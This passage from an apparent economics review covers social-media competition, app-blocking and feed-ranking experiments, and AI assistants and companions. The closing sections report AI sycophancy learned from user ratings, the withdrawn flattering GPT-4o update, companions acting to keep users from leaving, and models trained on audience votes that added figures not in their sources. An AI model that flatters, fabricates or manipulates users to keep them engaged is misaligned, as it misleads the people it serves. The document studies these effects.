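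Ichihashi and Kim also show how the same utility function could arise from habit. The user first decides which platforms to join. She then spends a fixed time a0 on each, regardless of how addictive it is. Later, her utility from spending time a on platform k depends on

a − a0·d_k,

so her earlier use has raised the amount she needs. If a0 is 20 minutes and d_k is 0.5, she needs ten minutes more than she would on a non-addictive platform to get the same utility. What she chooses now depends on what she did before, which is a preference shift under Franklin and colleagues' definition, since it includes habits.

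This version still assumes that she foresees the habit when she decides whether to join, although she ignores the future once she is scrolling. She may therefore stay away from a service because she knows she would overuse it. Ichihashi and Kim say that the model doesn't fit people who can join and then limit their use. It also doesn't cover people who fail to foresee the habit. The option to stay away doesn't protect them, so their results could be much worse. Suppose a user has two hours to spare, expects every app to have a d of zero, and never quits. A monopolist would raise d to 78 minutes, enough to fill her two hours, and her payoff would be −0.5 instead of 0. Two rivals would have no reason to stop even at that level, unless addictive design cost them money.

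People can learn to see such traps, but learning takes effort. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models this for contracts, where some consumers need more effort than others to understand the terms. Competition gives consumers a larger share of the gains, but it can also lead more of them to make that effort. Depending on how the effort required varies among consumers, they can end up worse off as a group than under monopoly, even though firms exploit fewer of them. Feeds may differ from contracts because their terms are rarely written down.

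In Ichihashi and Kim's model, using one app doesn't make another harder to put down. Suppose instead that a fraction s of each platform's addictiveness also applied to its rival. In the half-hour example, a platform that added a minute to its own d would then gain (1 − s)/2 minutes, which is half a minute if nothing carries over and zero if everything does. A firm that wants to steal business from its rival therefore gains much more by creating a habit of opening its own app than by creating a general appetite for short videos. Firms might still create that appetite if it increased the total time people spend on their phones.

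## Where people's time goes when one app is restricted

In Ichihashi and Kim's half-hour example, every minute that one platform gains comes from its rival. A real app might instead take time from television, sleep or dinner with friends. Economists measure this with a diversion ratio, the share of one app's lost time that goes to another specific app or activity. If people give up 30 minutes of Instagram and spend 6 of them on YouTube, the diversion ratio from Instagram to YouTube is 0.2. When the ratios to rival feeds add up to nearly 1, the platforms are dividing a fixed pool of attention, but the lower the total, the less one platform's growth takes from the others.

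### Blocking Instagram or YouTube

*Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025) estimated these ratios by blocking apps on people's phones. An earlier version, *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2022), describes the experiment in detail. In March 2021, Aridor recruited Android users, mostly through university participant pools, and paid them $50 each. Their median age was 23. They installed parental-control software that recorded the time they spent on each app, and most also installed a browser extension that tracked their computer use. After a week of normal use, the software blocked Instagram for 124 people and YouTube for 127, for one or two weeks. Another 123 people kept both apps.

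People who lost Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps than the control group did, and about 10% more on communication apps, though the latter increase is only marginally significant. Those who lost YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps but no more on other entertainment apps. The app store's categories don't match how people use the apps. It lists both TikTok and Instagram as social, but 92% of TikTok's users said they used it mainly for entertainment, as did 37% of Instagram's.

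These shifts were small in minutes. Other social apps gained about 4 minutes a day in each group, or 18% of the lost Instagram time and 9% of the lost YouTube time. These figures also include data from a smaller, earlier experiment. People seem to have spent most of the remaining time off their phones. In one set of estimates, Aridor's diversion ratio to everything off the phone is 0.82 for Instagram and 0.93 for YouTube.

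Those ratios are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Instagram runs from 0.26 to 0.94. Time "off the phone" also includes time on computers, where participants could still open the blocked app. The YouTube group watched about 9 more minutes of YouTube a day on computers.

### Paying people to use Facebook or Instagram less

*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise estimates from a much larger pair of experiments, in which the team paid people to cut their use of one app in June 2023. The team worked for Meta in *FTC v. Meta*, the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case, and presented some of this research there. Four of its nine members work at the consultancy Compass Lexecon. Meta supplied internal data but, according to the paper, did not fund the research.

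The Facebook experiment had 3,500 participants and the Instagram experiment had 2,768. In each, a random half could earn $4 for every hour they cut their use of the app below a personal baseline, and the other half received a fixed weekly payment. Software on participants' Android phones tracked the time they spent on every app. Payments depended on Meta's records, so nobody could earn money by switching from Facebook on a phone to Facebook on a laptop.

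Over the last three of the four weeks, the payments reduced phone time on Facebook by 56.0 minutes a day and on Instagram by 35.4, after the team weighted the samples to resemble each app's users. YouTube gained 6.674 minutes in the Instagram experiment, so the diversion ratio from Instagram to YouTube is

6.674/35.377 ≈ 0.19.

Its standard error of 0.061 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.31. The same calculation gives the other shares in the table.

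| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| Everything else on the phone | 18% | 5% |
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |

The first four rows add up to 19% of the time taken from Facebook and 45% of the time taken from Instagram. The true shares for rival feeds may be higher because people can also open feeds in a browser, and "off the phone" includes time on televisions and tablets. The 29% for Instagram is far below Aridor's 0.82 but within his confidence interval, so the two results are consistent.

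Goodman and colleagues explain the pattern with the economist Gary Becker's 1965 theory of time use. Someone who gives up an hour of Facebook has more time to spare, so each hour is worth less to her. That makes other activities that take time but little money, such as watching videos, more attractive, even if they serve a different purpose. Activities that already fill much of the day also tend to gain more. But that doesn't explain everything, because video feeds also seem to be unusually close substitutes for Instagram. People in the Instagram experiment averaged 32 minutes a day on YouTube, about 3% of a 17-hour waking day, yet YouTube received 19% of the time they gave up.

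### One person leaving and everyone leaving

In both studies, the participants' friends kept using their apps as before. If an app disappeared for everyone, the apps that its users and video creators moved to would become more attractive. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* in January 2025, when it was unclear whether an imminent US ban on TikTok would take effect.

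In one survey, 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 stated how much money they would need to give up another app for four weeks. Each person answered for Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat in three situations: TikTok stays available, only the participant leaves TikTok, and the government bans TikTok for everyone. One in ten participants were eligible to earn a randomly drawn payment for giving up the app if the payment exceeded the sum they had named, so they had no reason to misstate that sum.

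The table shows the percentage of people who valued the other app more in the first situation named than in the second, minus the percentage who valued it less.

| Other app | Leaving alone, compared with no ban | Ban, compared with no ban | Ban, compared with leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 | 25.0 |
| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

The difference between one person leaving TikTok and a ban for everyone is clearest with Snapchat. People use Snapchat mainly to message friends, so it is a poor replacement for someone who leaves TikTok alone. After a ban, their friends might spend more time there too. In a 2026 follow-up survey, 58.8% of respondents asked about Snapchat ranked the arrival of friends as the most important change after a ban. For YouTube, 60.5% chose the arrival of content creators.

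Feedback can make the total shift much larger than the initial one. Suppose ten people would move from TikTok to Snapchat if everyone else stayed put, and that every two people who move persuade one more to follow. Five more people then move, followed by two or three more, and the total approaches 20. A study that changed one person's access at a time would detect only the first ten. Feedback can also reduce the shift to Snapchat, since some people use Snapchat to share TikTok videos and might use it less if TikTok vanished.

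Bursztyn and colleagues also measured time use in a two-week challenge at the University of Chicago that limited students to a combined total of one hour a day on TikTok and Instagram. Among the 106 students in the final sample, use of the two apps fell by 31.7 minutes a day from the week before, and use of other social apps rose by 27.3 minutes. That implies a diversion ratio of 0.86, far above the estimates from studies of people who leave an app without their peers.

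This figure is probably too high. The challenge had no control group, and 808 students had originally enrolled. Time on all other apps rose by 44.5 minutes, although the limit freed only 31.7, so something else must have raised phone use by about 13 minutes. If all 13 minutes went to social apps, the ratio falls to 0.46. The start-up NOMO ran the challenge and supplied the data. Bursztyn is its founder and chief executive, and both he and Gentzkow own shares in it.

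### How the court in *FTC v. Meta* used substitution evidence

The Federal Trade Commission argued that Facebook and Instagram belong to a market for "personal social networking", or services that connect people with friends and family. The commission included Snapchat in that market but excluded TikTok and YouTube. Meta replied that it competes with every platform that competes for users' attention. The court ruled for Meta in November 2025. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the court found TikTok and YouTube to be reasonable substitutes for Meta's apps, based on evidence that consumers switch between platforms. The commission filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

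How the market is defined can determine whether a firm looks dominant. Aridor calculated each firm's market share from his participants' time, then summed the squares of those shares to get a standard concentration index. Values above 0.25 generally indicate high concentration. The index was 0.344 for social apps alone and 0.225 for social and entertainment apps together. He concludes that the relevant market is probably wider than the commission claimed and narrower than Meta claimed. Bursztyn and colleagues agree with the court's broader market and argue that evidence from people who leave an app individually understates how closely the social apps compete.

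Diversion also affects whether breaking up Meta would help users. Goodman and colleagues modelled a separation of Facebook and Instagram, treating the number of ads as the equivalent of a price for users. A joint owner has a reason to show more ads, because some of the users they drive off Facebook go to Instagram. It also has a reason to show fewer, because cutting the supply of ads on one app raises what advertisers will pay on the other. They estimate that users would gain almost nothing from a separation at best. If advertisers move between the two apps in proportion to market share, ads increase by 3.7% on Facebook and 9.8% on Instagram, and users lose about 1% of the benefit they get from the apps. With the commission's narrower market, the same model predicts that users would gain. The model doesn't cover addictive design or changes in taste, so it doesn't show whether separate owners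 would shape preferences more or less than Meta does.

### What diversion implies for shared influence

The low ratios for Facebook are inconsistent with platforms competing for a fixed amount of attention. If gains mirror losses, a feature that added 10 minutes a day to Facebook would take about 2 minutes from the other four apps and 4 from time off the phone. Business stealing would then be a much weaker motive for addictive design than in the half-hour example, and the typical user would be closer to Ichihashi and Kim's person with time to spare, whom a second platform tends to protect. The motive would be stronger for Instagram, where nearly half the added time would come from the other four apps. These are averages, so someone who has only half an hour could still be in the harmful case.

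Diversion also makes experiments that remove an app underestimate its influence. If a minute on any of the five apps shifts a user's tastes equally, a woman who gives up 35 minutes of Instagram and spends about 16 more on the other four reduces her total exposure by only 19 minutes. An experiment that compared her with someone who kept Instagram would detect about 55% of the influence of those 35 minutes. The figure for Facebook would be about 81%. If everyone left Instagram together, more of their time would probably move to other feeds, and the experiment would detect even less.

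Two apps can influence the same preference even when the diversion ratio between them is low. Someone might watch chess on YouTube in the evening and on Instagram at lunch, and never replace one with the other. The ratio between them would be zero, but both could be strengthening that person's taste for chess.

### Habits that outlast the block

Aridor kept recording app use for two weeks after he restored access. People who had lost Instagram for one week went straight back to their old level of use. Those who had lost it for two weeks used it about 5 minutes a day less than the control group. The YouTube group kept spending about 3 minutes a day more than the control group on newly installed apps. These results suggest that using an app makes people more likely to keep using it, but the fall in Instagram use came from the heaviest users and mostly disappears in an analysis that gives them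 less weight. The corresponding estimate for YouTube is too imprecise to show a change.

To estimate the role of inertia, Aridor modelled which app a person would use in each five-minute interval. In the model, the more time a person has spent on an app in the past two weeks, the more likely they are to choose it now. Removing this effect reduces predicted use of seven social and entertainment apps by 25.4%. The reduction is 33% for TikTok and 4% for Snapchat. Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023) reports a total reduction of about 30% from an earlier version of the model. Inertia here includes habit, the effort of finding an alternative, and the time a user has already put into setting up an app.

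If inertia is this strong, it may also explain some of the measured diversion. A person who loses Instagram may open Facebook because she already opens it every day, not because it is the best replacement. A new app that suited her better would then have a low diversion ratio because she hadn't tried it.

The main limit of all this evidence is that time use can differ from preference. Aridor's model assumes that the block changed people's recent use but not how much they liked each app. If losing Instagram did change their tastes, the model would count the change as inertia. The payments that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about come closer to measuring preference, but they put a value on a whole app, and part of that value may be fear of missing out.

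None of these experiments recorded what people watched. If the chess viewer loses Instagram and watches the same clips on YouTube, her time has moved without any change in her taste. Her hours may look the same if she keeps Instagram but gradually switches from chess to political quarrels. Even long use of an app can be weak evidence of liking it. One of Aridor's participants had opened Instagram by tapping the same spot on the home screen for four years. They removed the icon during the block, and after five days decided that the app wasn't important to them at all.

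## Changing three feeds at the same time

An experiment can alter what an app's feed contains instead of blocking the app. Researchers can do this without the platforms' help by asking people to install a browser extension that edits pages on their own computers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), used one to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time around the 2024 US presidential election.

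Their main concern was affective polarization, which means disliking supporters of the opposing political party more than supporters of one's own. It counts as a preference under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, and researchers can measure it outside the feed by asking the same survey questions before and after the feed changes.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition for "prosocial" ranking algorithms, meaning ones that might improve relations between groups. They tested three entries and two other rankers of their own choosing. Those two use text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund that part of the experiment.

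When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension collected about the first 50 posts and sent their text to the team's server. A ranker there could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay and came back unchanged. The last column of the table gives each ranker's effect on the polarization index in standard deviations, with the standard error in brackets.

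| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 (0.019) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage | −0.042 (0.017) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal voicing doubts about immigration | −0.020 (0.019) |
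| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value | −0.011 (0.018) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (0.017) |

The team screened more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. It assigned two sevenths of recruits to the control group and one seventh to each ranker. It ran follow-up surveys in the week before the November election and shortly before the January inauguration.

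The experiment ran for six months, including a period of normal use at the start. The first two rankers in the table started on 6 September. Software delays held up the other three until early October on X and Reddit and until 21 October on Facebook, so for about two weeks they altered only two of the three platforms.

### A small fall in polarization

Before the experiment began, Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes and a plan to pool the results from all five rankers. Their polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. On average, the rankers reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.004 to 0.050). The p-value is about 0.02, so the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing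 ten outcomes.

On the warmth scale alone, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so this result is less certain than the one for the full index. Warmer feelings towards the other party and cooler feelings towards one's own seem to have contributed about equally to the narrowing. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and feeling cooler towards one's own party isn't obviously an improvement.

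All five estimates point towards less polarization, but only those for Add News and for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic are statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show which ranker works best.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge (even with Add News), empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

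People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The team asked participants whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest fall in this index. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have replaced posts people valued.

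### Time spent on each platform

According to Stray and colleagues, the rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%. The team concludes that a platform can sometimes reduce polarization without losing engagement.

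The increase on X may apply only to the two bridging rankers. The paper's combined estimates for all five rankers match its separate estimates for those two to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. A simple average of the five individual estimates for X would be an increase of 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The statistical model probably explains the match. It compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days past their start date, and it starts the control group's count in September, so the three rankers that began in October would have had no control users to compare with.

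Changing all three platforms together also makes it harder to interpret the time spent on any one of them. People may have used X more because they preferred the new ranking there, or because Facebook and Reddit had become less appealing. The second explanation could account for the whole increase only if 57% of the time lost by Facebook and Reddit moved to X. That seems high, since Goodman and colleagues found that only 19% of lost Facebook time went to four other apps combined. Some of the increase probably came from X's new ranking, but the experiment can't measure how much.

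X would need that number to decide whether to adopt a prosocial ranker on its own. If Facebook and Reddit kept their usual feeds, X might lose user time to them that it didn't lose when all three feeds changed.

### Changing X alone, or Facebook and Instagram alone

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 that changed only the feed on X. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. After three days of normal use, an extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own controls, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study.

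Seeing fewer of these posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while seeing more made them 2.48 degrees cooler. These opposite effects make it more plausible that the posts themselves were responsible. Neither change had a significant effect on engagement.

The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found is a narrowing of the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Stray and colleagues treat the two figures as similar, but if half of that narrowing came from warmer feelings towards the other party, their comparable figure would be about 0.7 degrees.

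Changing three feeds for months may therefore have had less effect than changing one for a week. One reason could be that the extensions reached different shares of people's use. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to visit X every day and only through the browser, and participants' feeds were open for an average of 44 minutes a day. In the three-platform experiment, active time on all three sites together averaged about 8.5 minutes a day. The samples and the posts affected also differed, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be the same.

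Stray and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political ads or restored chronological order. These experiments found no effect on polarization. One possible explanation is that people's other feeds stayed the same and outweighed the change. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after altering X alone, so changing several platforms isn't always necessary.

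The type of change may matter more. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no effect on affective polarization. Changing the order or sources of posts affects hostile content only indirectly, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted it directly. A small effect may also go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations, an experiment needs a standard error just below 0.010, and the three-platform experiment's was 0.012.

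### Hiding toxic posts on several platforms

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested a simpler change on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads. After two weeks of normal use, their browser extension began hiding posts and comments from the treatment group if a classifier predicted that more than 30% of readers would call them toxic. Over six weeks, it hid 7% of what the group would have seen.

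Treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9.2%) on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related sites that the extension didn't alter, mainly other social media such as Reddit. These figures can't be used to calculate a diversion ratio, because the 1.3 minutes covers only Facebook and leaves out Twitter and YouTube. But they suggest that even when three platforms clean up their feeds together, some users shift time to platforms that haven't.

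Less use doesn't necessarily mean people were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than further neutral ones. Toxic posts may therefore attract attention from people who would rather not see them.

A newer experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), complicates this picture. The researchers hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, once during the 2024 election campaign and again in 2025. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%, but symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25). The share of people with at least moderate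 symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points.

Part of the control group had a similar number of posts hidden at random. Their symptoms didn't rise, so losing posts in general is unlikely to explain the result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people also learn from toxic posts what their friends and political allies care about. When a toxic political post clearly favored one party, that party was usually the user's own. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among treated users, although only the 2025 participants answered that question both before and after the six weeks.

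The estimated harm was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook, 0.21 for those who mainly used X and 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit. People chose their own platforms, so these estimates don't show how much of the effect came from each one. Those who prefer Reddit may react differently to losing toxic posts, wherever they read them.

The three-platform ranking experiment found no effect on well-being, even for the ranker that moved toxic posts down. That ranker kept the posts in the feed, and the well-being survey asked about good moods instead of clinical symptoms, so this finding doesn't directly conflict with the mental-health result. The mental-health result comes from 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. Researchers should repeat the study with a larger sample before anyone bases policy on it, but the result is a reason to measure more than polarization.

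### Dividing the effect among platforms

An experiment that changes three feeds together estimates the difference between changing all of them and changing none. The 0.027 fall in polarization could have come entirely from the change to X's feed, equally from all three changes, or from a combined effect that occurs only when all three feeds change. One change could also have increased polarization while the other two reduced it by more.

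Stray and colleagues come closest to separating the platforms when they exclude everyone who used X on their computer during the initial period. The estimated fall is then 0.015 instead of 0.027, and is no longer statistically significant. If they exclude only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate is again 0.027. It is therefore unclear whether X accounts for much of the effect, especially since people who avoid X also differ in other ways from those who use it.

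The same check shows that many participants had fewer than three altered feeds. More than half of the survey responses came from people with no recorded X use in the initial period. People could qualify by using just one of the three platforms, so the average effect covers people who had one, two or three feeds changed.

A factorial experiment would separate the platforms' effects. Researchers would recruit people who use all three platforms and randomly assign them to eight groups, one for each combination of altered and unaltered feeds. The results in this table are invented.

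| Feeds altered | Fall in polarization (thousandths of a standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Facebook | 6 |
| X | 10 |
| Reddit | 4 |
| Facebook and X | 20 |
| Facebook and Reddit | 11 |
| X and Reddit | 15 |
| All three | 30 |

The three separate effects add up to 20, but the joint effect is 30. Facebook and X together produce 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each of the other pairs produces 1 more. These extra effects, called interactions, account for 6 of the remaining 10, and the other 4 appear only when all three feeds change.

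The table also shows why experiments on single platforms can disagree. Changing Facebook's feed reduces polarization by 6 if it changes first, but by a further 15 if X and Reddit have already changed. Changing last reduces polarization by 19 for X and 10 for Reddit, so the three effects of changing last add up to 44, compared with a joint effect of 30. A factorial experiment would measure all of these quantities, but dividing the 30 among the firms would still require a rule for allocating the interactions.

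Such an experiment would need a very large sample if the effects were as small as those Stray and colleagues found. Suppose their effect of 0.027 divides equally among the three platforms, at 0.009 each, with no interactions. With eight equal groups and the same precision per person as in their study, the experiment would need about 106,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one platform's effect. Detecting an interaction between two platforms would take 16 times as many people, or about 1.7 million, if the interaction were half as large as one platform's effect.

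Recruitment for the three-platform experiment cost more than $400,000, or about $43 for each person in the final sample. At that rate, recruiting 106,000 people would cost around $4.5 million. The team reports that it had nearly exhausted market-research firms' supply of suitable people for several weeks. Stronger changes to the feeds would reduce the number of people needed, but an experiment on this scale would probably need the platforms to cooperate by identifying the same people across their services and coordinating which feeds each person saw.

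### Phones, dropouts and lasting effects

These extensions work only on computers, and most social media use is on phones. About half of the participants in the three-platform ranking experiment said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only 8.5 minutes. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if platforms also changed their phone apps. That seems likely, but people who still use social media on a computer may not react like everyone else.

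The platforms' own algorithms also continued much as before. In the 2022 toxicity experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube sent both groups equally toxic posts, counting those the extension then hid. If a platform made the change itself, its models would retrain on the new behaviour, and the people who write posts would adjust too. Treated users' posts and comments became 25% to 30% less toxic, so the effects of changing everyone's feed might spread in ways that an experiment on scattered individuals can't detect.

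Many people dropped out of the ranking experiment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 5,294 still had it on 10 January and 3,739 completed the last survey. About 53% of the final sample answered at least one follow-up survey. The rate was almost the same in the treatment and control groups, so dropouts are less likely to have biased the comparison. But people who keep an extension for months may respond differently from those who remove it after a day.

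Stray and colleagues' main estimate is partly a short-term effect, although they believe they measured a settled effect because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. The estimate pools both follow-up surveys, and about 60% of the responses came from the one before the election. By then, three of the rankers had been changing Facebook for only one or two weeks.

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, seeing fewer hostile posts made people less angry and sad while they were using X, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth towards the other party was still present the day after the study. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found in their 2026 toxicity experiment that symptoms were 0.17 standard deviations higher after six weeks and still 0.13 higher after twelve, although many people had dropped out by then. Stray and colleagues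 did their last survey while the rankers were still running, so we can't tell from it whether people stayed slightly warmer towards the other party after their old feeds returned.

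## AI assistants and companions competing for the same people

The browser extensions in those experiments could move, hide or add posts that somebody else had written. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its reply for one person, after she has told it what she is thinking of doing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February 2026 and note that several rivals report hundreds of millions. People consult these assistants about money, jobs, health and legal problems.

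Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell the conversation itself, as friendship, romance or emotional support. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

### How an assistant learns to agree

To train an assistant on approval, a firm collects judgements of the assistant's replies, for instance by asking people which of two they prefer. The firm trains a second model to predict those judgements, then trains the assistant to produce more of the replies that the second model scores highly.

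Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) traces it to training on consumers' preferences, and warns that it might distort people's beliefs in the long run even if it satisfies them in the short run. For example, suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants to quit her job and stream chess for a living. One reply praises her courage, and another asks how much she has saved. If people rate the first kind of reply slightly higher on average, the assistant learns to praise such plans whether or not they are good.

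A firm can also train for retention, by rewarding long conversations or return visits. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) give the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement. They hypothesize that such training can produce a companion that acts anxious about being left, and they leave this for others to test. The same behaviour could come from training text in which people cling to one another.

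A recommender can show the chess streamer only what somebody has already made, and it infers her opinions mostly from what she watches. An assistant can write an argument for her exact plan, and she has usually told it what she is inclined to do. Its influence may also extend well beyond the app, since she could lose a salary by following bad advice, whereas a feed that misjudges her wastes an evening. The firm records the thumbs-up she gives on the day of the advice and probably never learns how the plan turned out.

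In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too heavily. According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its manner slightly off, but none of the company's release checks measured sycophancy specifically.

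Firms that run such tests keep whichever version people prefer in the short term, so they can end up with a flattering assistant that nobody planned. The episode doesn't show that pressure from rivals caused OpenAI's mistake, since a monopolist that trained on the same ratings could have made it too.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried to produce this kind of failure deliberately. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each character, it read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

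El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or story, and the audience votes between them. Training discards the loser and makes the model more likely to write messages like the winner. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of the two messages, which could teach it which parts of a pitch worked.

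A majority vote can magnify a weak preference. If each of 20 voters independently has a 55% chance of preferring the more exaggerated message, that message wins about 67% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. Training data based on these votes would then show a stronger preference for exaggeration than the audience has.

The table gives El and Zou's results for text feedback. The second column shows how often the trained model's messages beat the untrained model's, so 50% would be a tie.

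| Task and model | Win rate | Problem GPT-4o looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
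| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking claim is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The 7.5% is the trained model's lead over an even split, and the 188.6% is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. "Disinformation" here means any figure that the source didn't contain. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. Llama's posts also became more popular with the audience, but they contained fewer such figures than before.

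Some of the paper's other pairs of headline results combine figures from different models. El and Zou report a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama after text feedback and the rise comes from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. The mismatch matters little here, because election disinformation rose by between 22% and 27% for both models under both methods.

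The choice of audience has a larger effect on what the models learn. When El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles, the trained models still won by similar or larger margins. But the average rise in election disinformation disappeared, and the rise on social media fell from 71% to 9%. Populist language, however, rose by 19% instead of 10%.

All this is more accurately described as the result of training on approval, though El and Zou present it as the result of competition. During training, the same model writes both messages, and there are always exactly two. A monopolist could run the same procedure to learn which of its own drafts sold better, and it would get the same model. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to keep the training method fixed and vary the market. They might start with one seller whose customers can refuse to buy, then add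 rivals whose models adapt to one another.

Competition could still affect whether a firm decides to train this way at all. Each character has to choose one of the two messages, so a better pitch can only win sales by taking them from the rival, and a firm with no rivals would have less to gain from it. The experiment doesn't test the firm's decision to train. It also doesn't measure preference shifts, because the characters' biographies stay the same throughout. A real shopper might also find out that a product isn't what the pitch claimed, which El and Zou acknowledge could discourage fabrication.

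### When the user says goodbye

Real companion apps offer more direct evidence of what firms do to hold people's attention. De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one, so a firm can often tell when someone is about to leave.

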